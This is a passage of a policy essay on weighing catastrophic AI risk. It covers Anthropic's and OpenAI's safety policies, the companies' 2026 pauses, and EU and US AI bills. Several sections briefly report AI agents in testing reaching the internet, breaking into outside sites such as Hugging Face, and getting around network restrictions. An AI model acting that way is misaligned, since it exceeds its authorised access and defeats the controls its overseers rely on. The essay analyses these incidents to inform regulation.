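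If waiting no longer helps, the theories give different verdicts. Suppose nobody knows who will get ill. Each person then exchanges a 3% risk of early death from disease for a 1% risk from the launch. A contractualist who judges the launch by each person's prospects can therefore justify it to everyone, including the 20 million opponents, unless they have a further objection, such as that nobody should gamble with their lives.

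Now suppose everyone knows who is ill. The healthy people gain nothing and still face the 1% risk. But each sick person will otherwise die, which is a much stronger complaint, so comparing people one at a time still favours the launch, even if only one person is sick. A theory that permits a million expected deaths to save one life can't be a complete guide to catastrophic risk. A contractualist would have to admit that the number of people at risk also matters.

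Considering outcomes has the opposite problem. If the launch goes wrong, 100 million people have the strongest possible complaint, and a contractualist who never discounts complaints for probability would have to take them equally seriously whether the risk was one in a billion or 1%. That would block almost every new technology. Yet it might not block this one, since the patients who die without the cures lose their lives too.

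Hansson's criterion is the most useful here because it depends on facts that a regulator can check. The launch works to everyone's advantage if anyone might need the cures and everyone will be able to get them. If the company plans to charge a price that a fifth of the population can't afford, those people bear the same risk as everyone else and get little in return, so the criterion doesn't allow the company to expose them to it. The company could remove this objection by guaranteeing access in advance. The criterion still doesn't limit the total risk.

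In Jones's model, the certain death of 10% of people is equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people have the instinct that these aren't equivalent. That instinct seems sound, because a country that loses a million people still has hospitals, schools and families to look after the survivors, while a failed launch in this example would leave no survivors. The launch is therefore harder to justify than it would be if only the expected number of deaths mattered, though nobody has a good way to say by how much.

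### What would the public accept?

The example assumes that most people would welcome the gamble. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that casts doubt on this. Half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the survey doesn't show whether most Australians would accept the risk.

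Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. On Bostrom's most optimistic assumptions, that would be a bad trade, because about 22% of people would die of other causes during the delay, while the risk would fall by only 4.5 percentage points. But Noetel's summary of the question doesn't mention cures that would be delayed, so respondents may not have considered them.

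The survey's main finding is that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. This is hard to reconcile with another result: up to half of the respondents were apparently willing to consider a 1% risk when the question offered large benefits. People probably want AI to be very safe in general but become more willing to consider risks when they hear about the possible benefits. A regulator who quoted only one of these results could make the public look either extremely cautious or surprisingly willing to take risks.

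The article is Noetel's own summary, written to argue for stronger regulation, and it paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them. The full wording should be in the technical report, which the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to November 2025. The wording matters because "catastrophic" could mean anything from thousands of deaths to extinction. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, so some may have rejected the 1% risk because they didn't believe the figure.

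Other surveys measure what people expect rather than what risks they would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The Institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and the question covers only the case where safeguards are missing. Someone could agree with that statement and still accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer.

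Australia and the United States are also rich countries. If Jones is right that poorer people would accept larger gambles for higher living standards, surveys in poorer countries might find more support, unless people there expect the benefits to go to someone else, in which case they might find less.

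## Have AI developers' proportionate safety policies held?

AI companies still mostly decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk to impose on the public, under safety policies that they write and can change. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic says that risk governance should be "proportional", but in February 2026 it withdrew the policy's central promise.

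### The original promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version of the company's policy to repeat this promise. It argues that safeguards should match the risk each model poses, so that the strictest ones don't hold back fairly harmless models.

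The policy relied on capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed stricter protection against misuse and theft, which Anthropic called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed it and pause training on any equally capable model until it had ASL-3 security in place.

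Anthropic wrote in one footnote that when several temporary safeguards were good enough, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. This resembles the courts' necessity step, but ALARP would usually have required the safest safeguard.

The policy, written in advance, did constrain Anthropic at least once, without anyone having to be harmed first. By May 2025 the company could no longer make a strong case that its newest models were safely below the weapons threshold, so it activated ASL-3, even though it couldn't show that the risk was high. In a post explaining the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against dangerous questions and answers, and describes the cost as reasonable.

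But Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that same month to exclude theft by employees with access to the model's weights. It said that the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference. This is plausible, but relaxing the standard just as it took effect is likely to raise some suspicion.

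Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in the policy's first year. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It also had not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It argued that rushing makes tests worse and that nobody can yet predict such margins with confidence. The company disclosed its lapses, whereas NASA's senior officials never heard about the waived launch constraint. Both of its reasons are sensible, but it still twice weakened a requirement after missing it.

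The promise also had an exception that depended on competitors' actions, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act.

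### What became a goal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and that developers make a "strong argument" that their most capable models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations by itself.

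Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for its safety work. These are "not hard commitments", but the company will grade its own progress in public and try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

Version 3.0 abolished one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that the ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

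Crossing the threshold would not have stopped the model's release, because the required security was already in place, but Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals their developers never intended. It published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. The change didn't save Anthropic from a pause in February, but it removed an obligation just as the company was struggling to show that the obligation didn't apply.

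### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if only careful companies pause, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that the models would help anyone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether they would, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement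 alone, since researchers at RAND, an American think tank, describe the strongest level of security as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the early design based its goals on what would make the risk low, with too little regard for what a company could achieve. At the higher thresholds, compliance might have meant pausing for years. He also thinks the design distorted Anthropic's judgment. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. He expects difficult but achievable goals to work better, because staff and managers would be embarrassed to miss them.

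His account of the pressure is convincing, and it fits what happened at Thiokol, where managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a customer. But it supports another remedy at least as well, letting someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of an unwelcome finding, which makes it easier to be honest but also means that an honest finding changes less. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, still normally make the final decision.

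Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

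They still see some losses. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation.

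Williams and Freund also name promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or to get board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability. I think this is the strongest criticism.

 The argument about competitors excuses only those safeguards that are expensive enough to cost Anthropic its place in the race, and these are not.

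The softer goals have had some effect. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of breaking through its weapons filters by 1 January 2027, one that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set the comparison in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal of producing policy proposals on how fast AI development should go.

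### What a competitor's behaviour changes

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying development in two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay development to do so.

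Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, one careful and one careless. Neither commitment applies, because the first requires Anthropic to have a lead and the second requires both competitors to be careful. One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty to wait. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

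Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

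| Policy | Starting point | What can change it | If the evidence about competitors is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Full safeguards | An extreme emergency | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Full safeguards | A competitor nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards stay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Full safeguards | A competitor's confirmed release without comparable safeguards | Safeguards stay |
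| Anthropic, 2026 | ASL-3 safeguards | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all competitors are careful | No duty to delay |

The last column shows that Anthropic now has to justify raising its safeguards, whereas it once had to justify lowering them.

OpenAI's clause keeps the burden on the company that wants to relax its safeguards, but the conditions are easier to meet than they look. It isn't hard to be safer than a competitor with almost no safeguards. Once that competitor has released its model, almost anything OpenAI does will add little to the overall risk, which is how baseline drift begins.

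### Reporting the total

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the total risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies.

If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument about marginal risk plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

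This improves on a policy that mentioned marginal risk only in a footnote. Anthropic now has to write down the total, so a series of small increases should be easier to notice. But the policy has no equivalent of HSE's upper limit, so no total automatically stops a release. It also requires outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

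Later revisions gave outsiders slightly more power. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an external review, and the reviewers need its approval. The April changes also clarified that Anthropic may pause even when its commitments don't require it to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But the company now has to show the full versions to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them.

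Anthropic has also kept adjusting its thresholds. In February, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a team backed by experts. Since May, it has covered only models that could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, but the weapon now has to be only comparable to COVID-19 rather than far worse.

The threshold for automated AI research has proved harder to define. Anthropic illustrates the pace of progress by multiplying the growth in computing power by the improvement in algorithms. If each is threefold in a year, progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which would require 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

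Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Ninefold a year is threefold every six months, so the tools have doubled the pace. But under the July revision this doesn't count toward the threshold, because progress is no faster than it was before. (A model could still cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.) Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may simply continue. That makes sense for detecting an acceleration. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic has to consider delays under its commitments about competitors, and AI systems that do much of a company's research could be dangerous even at a steady pace.

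### What made companies stop in 2026?

The first notable restraint of the year came in April, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Neither a rule nor an incident prompted the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking. The 2025 version had listed hacking as a capability to watch, but Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed even that. Anthropic therefore gave up sales to the general public that its policy would have allowed.

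Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models reached the internet and broke into other organisations' sites, so far without serious consequences.

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed these incidents. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was the target of the most prominent break-in. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it paused further training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around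 internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving government sites.

A rule written in advance did play some part in OpenAI's decision to pause some work on its unreleased model Astra. The Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach this level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). But OpenAI had discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack less than a month earlier, so it's hard to tell how much the threshold led to the pause and how much the attack did.

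OpenAI later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is more encouraging than the pauses, because a test found the problem before customers had the model. If OpenAI had decided beforehand which results would block a release, this was calibrated risk acceptance. If it decided only after seeing the results, it may still have chosen correctly, but future management could choose differently on the same evidence. At a minimum, the decision delayed a product while OpenAI's competitors were still releasing theirs.

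Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. The halt also had a drawback for safety, since those tests are one way to learn what a model can do.

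Its larger delay is harder to classify. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices. Anthropic plans to use the extra time to improve security and move technical staff to safety work. Tahiti Infos reports that more than 100 people will follow the dozens who have already moved. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

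Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he presents it as a step Anthropic took on its own. The incidents that summer probably influenced the decision even if none of them triggered it. Weak test environments had failed, and part of the work is to secure the computing systems in which Anthropic tests new models.

Amodei describes the delays in launching models as "costly". They came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which had listed its shares on 19 November. Its value reached $2 trillion that day, then fell to about $1.3 trillion. But OpenAI had also paused some of its training that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost less ground than six weeks of delay would suggest.

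The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but thinks that at other times it doesn't, and that its example still encourages others to race. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote, in a post quoted by Common Dreams (2026), that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He meant its lobbying, including for its own draft bill, but a six-week delay is also an action and should count in the company's favour.

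The delay also weakens Anthropic's case for the February rewrite. If it can postpone a model by six weeks without a matching promise from its competitors, it could have promised in advance to do so under stated conditions. Karnofsky would answer that nobody can specify those conditions well enough, and that a bad commitment can force a company into a pointless pause. That is a good argument against promising to stop for years, but a much weaker one against a short delay with a fixed review date, which is close to what Anthropic has now chosen. Anthropic will assess its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, but it will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory.

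## How do AI laws and bills weigh burden against protection?

When a law takes safety decisions away from companies, its drafters have to decide how much burden a given amount of protection is worth and who has to prove what. The EU's AI Act leaves much of this to a regulator and to developers. In the United States, the debate is mostly about when the government may stop a model.

### How much testing may the EU demand?

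Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the large-scale risks those models pose. Mougan and colleagues drew their method from European AI Office workshops on how much testing a regulator can lawfully require. The method's necessity step rules out any test that a cheaper one can match.

Suppose a regulator can choose among five versions of the three hacking tests, and somebody has scored how much each one reveals. (All of these figures are invented.)

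| Test | Cost | Information score | Does a cheaper test reveal as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval, short | $10,000 | 20 | No |
| BountyBench, short | $50,000 | 45 | No |
| HonestCyberEval, long | $60,000 | 30 | Yes, short BountyBench |
| CyberGym | $300,000 | 75 | No |
| BountyBench, long | $400,000 | 60 | Yes, CyberGym |

The regulator can rule out the two long versions. The other three lie on a Pareto frontier, meaning the regulator can learn more only by paying more. If it considered a score below 30 too low to be useful, it would rule out the cheapest test too.

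Real tests don't produce a single score, and their results depend on the tester's setup. Mougan and colleagues therefore want several measures of information, each with its uncertainty.

The method leaves the regulator to decide whether CyberGym's extra 30 points justify an extra $250,000. She could estimate how likely the harder test is to change her decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it reveals a danger the cheaper test missed, and that acting on the result would avoid $100 million in expected harm. The extra information is then worth about $1 million, so the harder test is worth the extra cost. If acting on the result would avoid only $10 million in expected harm, the information is worth about $100,000, which is less than the extra $250,000.

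Even then, she might be able to require it. The burden has to *clearly* outweigh the benefit to rule it out, which gives her some of the leeway a British inspector has under the gross disproportion test, though nobody has suggested by what factor the burden must exceed the benefit. EU law also requires her to take a precautionary approach, and Mougan and colleagues think the need to keep testing until she is confident should carry considerable weight. EU courts allow regulators some discretion in technical assessments that a judge couldn't easily repeat.

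Starting with the cheap test saves money only if a model that fails it really lacks the ability being tested. A cheap test that doesn't bring out a model's abilities, a problem some of Anthropic's once had, could clear a dangerous model. The cheap test may also be a formality for the strongest models. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview will almost certainly pass it and go on to the expensive tests.

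The method is much more specific about the developer's burden than about the public's. The developer's burden includes the cost of designing a test, the cost of running it, and any disruption to the company or its users. The danger to everyone else is included only through an estimate of the model's risk. An official may therefore have a documented cost for the burden but only a rough estimate of the danger, which makes the burden easier to defend in an argument. The official can reduce that burden by having a public laboratory design a test once for every developer. Each company then pays only to run it, and a test that was excessive may become proportionate.

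### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Under the AI Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the law, the developer decides first what to do about test results. Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter requires it to divide each danger into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin. By signing, it promises to go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria.

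This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's original safety policy did, and gives a regulator something to hold the developer to. But the Code has no equivalent of HSE's upper limit, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

The AI Act's wording is closer to ALARP for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The supplier must design the system to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Taken literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because a precaution can be feasible and still cost far more than it is worth. However, the Act doesn't define "acceptable", so a supplier could decide that a small improvement isn't needed.

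Suppliers will also have longer to comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

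The concern about burden is fair, because it is hard to comply with a rule when nobody has written the details. But the delay harms people whom faulty hiring systems reject. HSE also often lacks established standards for a new technology, and it applies the general duty anyway. The EU could likewise have applied its rules without waiting for standards and been lenient with companies that made an honest attempt to comply.

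### One number in three American texts

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed it, partly because it exempts smaller companies from burdens they "should not bear". In July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's own draft in October.

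All three use the same amount of harm, and Anthropic took its figure from California law.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | The same |
| Causes that count | Expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without human oversight; a model evading control | Similar, but also help with cyber weapons | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
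| What the government can do | Require disclosure | Require disclosure and outside assessment, and suspend a model | Require disclosure and outside assessment, and ask a judge to suspend a model |

What a law covers depends as much on which causes of harm it counts as on its damage threshold. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to find software flaws but directs the attack himself. The FRONTIER Act covers him if the model helps him make a cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's draft for omitting AI-powered fraud. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include it, but only if a model commits the fraud without oversight and takes more than $1 billion at once.

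SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped with 1,000 separate attacks that each did $10 million of damage, none would reach the threshold, even though the total would be $10 billion. The EU counts more kinds of harm, including disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more risks than any American state law.

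Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly prevent baseline drift. They let a developer disregard information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same ones. But the FRONTIER Act's clause on weapons covers only help that "is not publicly available", so a company could argue that an open model has already made the help public.

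### Reporting a risk and stopping a model

When a risk meets the definition in California's SB 53, a large developer has to explain how it is dealing with that risk, but the law doesn't let the state stop a model's release. In the federal texts, the number used in that definition also helps determine when the government may intervene.

A report costs little and may achieve nothing, while blocking a model can be very expensive but may prevent the harm altogether. Let H be the possible harm, p its probability, q the chance that the measure prevents it, and C the cost of the measure. In a simple cost-benefit comparison, the measure is worth taking if

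p × q × H > C

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack would do $2 billion of damage. A report costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of leading someone to prevent the attack, so it is worth requiring once p exceeds 0.5%. Blocking the model costs $500 million and would certainly prevent the attack, so it is worth doing only once p exceeds 25%. A disproportion factor of 10 would lower these thresholds to 0.05% and 2.5%, but the second would still be 50 times the first.

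All three texts specify the size of the harm but leave its probability to words such as "foreseeable". The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk both for company reporting and for government blocking of a model. Blocking also requires that the risk be "present or impending", but that concerns timing, not probability. A judge who didn't want officials to block models on weak evidence might decide that "material" means fairly likely. Companies could then stop reporting less likely catastrophes, even though reports on those are the most clearly worth the burden. Defining "material" separately for reporting and blocking would prevent this.

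A fixed harm threshold can also rank dangers in the wrong order. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage wouldn't block a model under Anthropic's draft. If the chance of that damage were 90%, the expected loss would be $810 million. A 1% chance of $2 billion in damage has an expected loss of $20 million, yet a judge might find that damage foreseeable.

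Mother Jones goes further and claims that the government couldn't regulate a model likely to kill only a few people, which is too strong because Anthropic's draft requires developers to test their models and disclose the findings whether or not anyone tries to block the models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied in a statement reproduced by thezvi that companies would remain liable for smaller harms. But liability usually compensates people after they have been hurt, so it doesn't replace the power to stop a model beforehand.

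thezvi raises a better objection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing anyone or doing $1 billion of damage, so he thinks these thresholds would not have been triggered, although any reasonable person would want a report. He is right about blocking but not entirely right about reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report any "loss of control" of a model, whether or not it hurts anyone. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. SB 53 is weaker here, because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. An event that a company can observe makes a better trigger for a report than a forecast of how many people might die.

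### Benefits that outweigh a catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

This avoids two of the mistakes that critics of proportionality worry about. The developer has to discount uncertain benefits as well as uncertain harms. It also has to cite the benefits of the specific model, so it can't rely on what AI in general might one day do for medicine.

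But the test has no necessity step. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion. ALARP would plainly require it, but the model passes without it. The Commerce Department, which would run the scheme, could close this gap because it would write minimum requirements for developers' safety policies and review them every year.

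Licensed outside assessors would apply the test at least every six months. If they found that an earlier favourable verdict no longer held, they would have to report it within seven days, which guards against complacency. A developer that failed would have to explain how it planned to fix the problem. It could be fined for not responding, but the bill sets no fine for failing the test.

Only "very large" developers need these assessors, meaning companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. As with Silicon Valley Bank, size is an imperfect measure of danger. A company that spent $9 billion might build an equally capable model and avoid the assessment. Officials could raise the thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the department would need Congress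 to extend the law to those models.

### Stop first or argue first?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before a dispute over it is resolved. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip these steps in an emergency. The first order would last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

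The Secretary could restrict only certain users or uses, for example by blocking requests for exploits without restricting hospitals. The bill's section on these orders doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrower option or to consider what hospitals would lose. The section relies mainly on time limits to keep the burden down.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the draft's requirement that the court decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. This is close to the opposite of how EU courts treat technical assessments. The difference matters most when experts disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or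 an abuse of discretion, so a reasonable order based on disputed evidence would stand. Under Anthropic's draft, the same evidence might not convince the judge, in which case the model would stay available.

The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

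The court does consider that harm when it decides whether a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, which it must find before blocking the model. But this tests only whether the danger passes a threshold, not how far it exceeds it. Suppose blocking either of two models would cost $3 billion, and one might seriously injure 60 people while the other might kill 600,000. Both pass the threshold, and if the judge then considers only the harm from blocking, the $3 billion counts equally against stopping either one. A judge who weighed both sides would see a much stronger case for blocking the second.

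American judges usually consider the hardship to both sides before they issue an injunction, so a sensible judge might do so even if the bill names only one side. The developer's lawyers would argue that Congress left out the other side on purpose. A short clause telling judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available would resolve the ambiguity.

Calvin's other complaint is about the states. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, while the FRONTIER Act would not block them. Eight states are already trying to use this power, thezvi reports. In their suit against OpenAI, they have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Calvin concludes that the draft would leave people less protected than they are under existing law.

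### Anthropic's reply and a partial defence

Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to workplace safety law, under which officials can ask a court to act quickly in an emergency. He also accepted that the standard for using the power mustn't be so high that nobody uses it. He promised to revise the draft's limits on state law, and said it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. In his statement, he didn't answer Calvin's point about weighing only one side.

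thezvi rejects the comparison with workplace safety, because an ordinary accident doesn't threaten permanent loss of control over the future. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. Cimino's analogy is better than thezvi allows, since a judge can stop dangerous work before hearing from the employer. What makes the draft slow is the detailed case that officials would have to present. Calvin says that this includes showing why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, which amounts to a necessity test for protecting the public.

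Cimino also said the draft lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model, and presented this as a response to the summer's incidents. The FRONTIER Act had already given the Secretary that power in July.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more sympathetic, in comments thezvi also reproduces. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is weakest on Commerce's powers to write rules and shut models down. Bullock thinks someone who takes safety seriously might still limit both powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them.

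Anthropic has reason to worry about this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, and that in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when it published the framework behind the draft, according to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company in that position can sincerely fear abuse of government power and also have a commercial interest in keeping that power weak, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive shaped the text.

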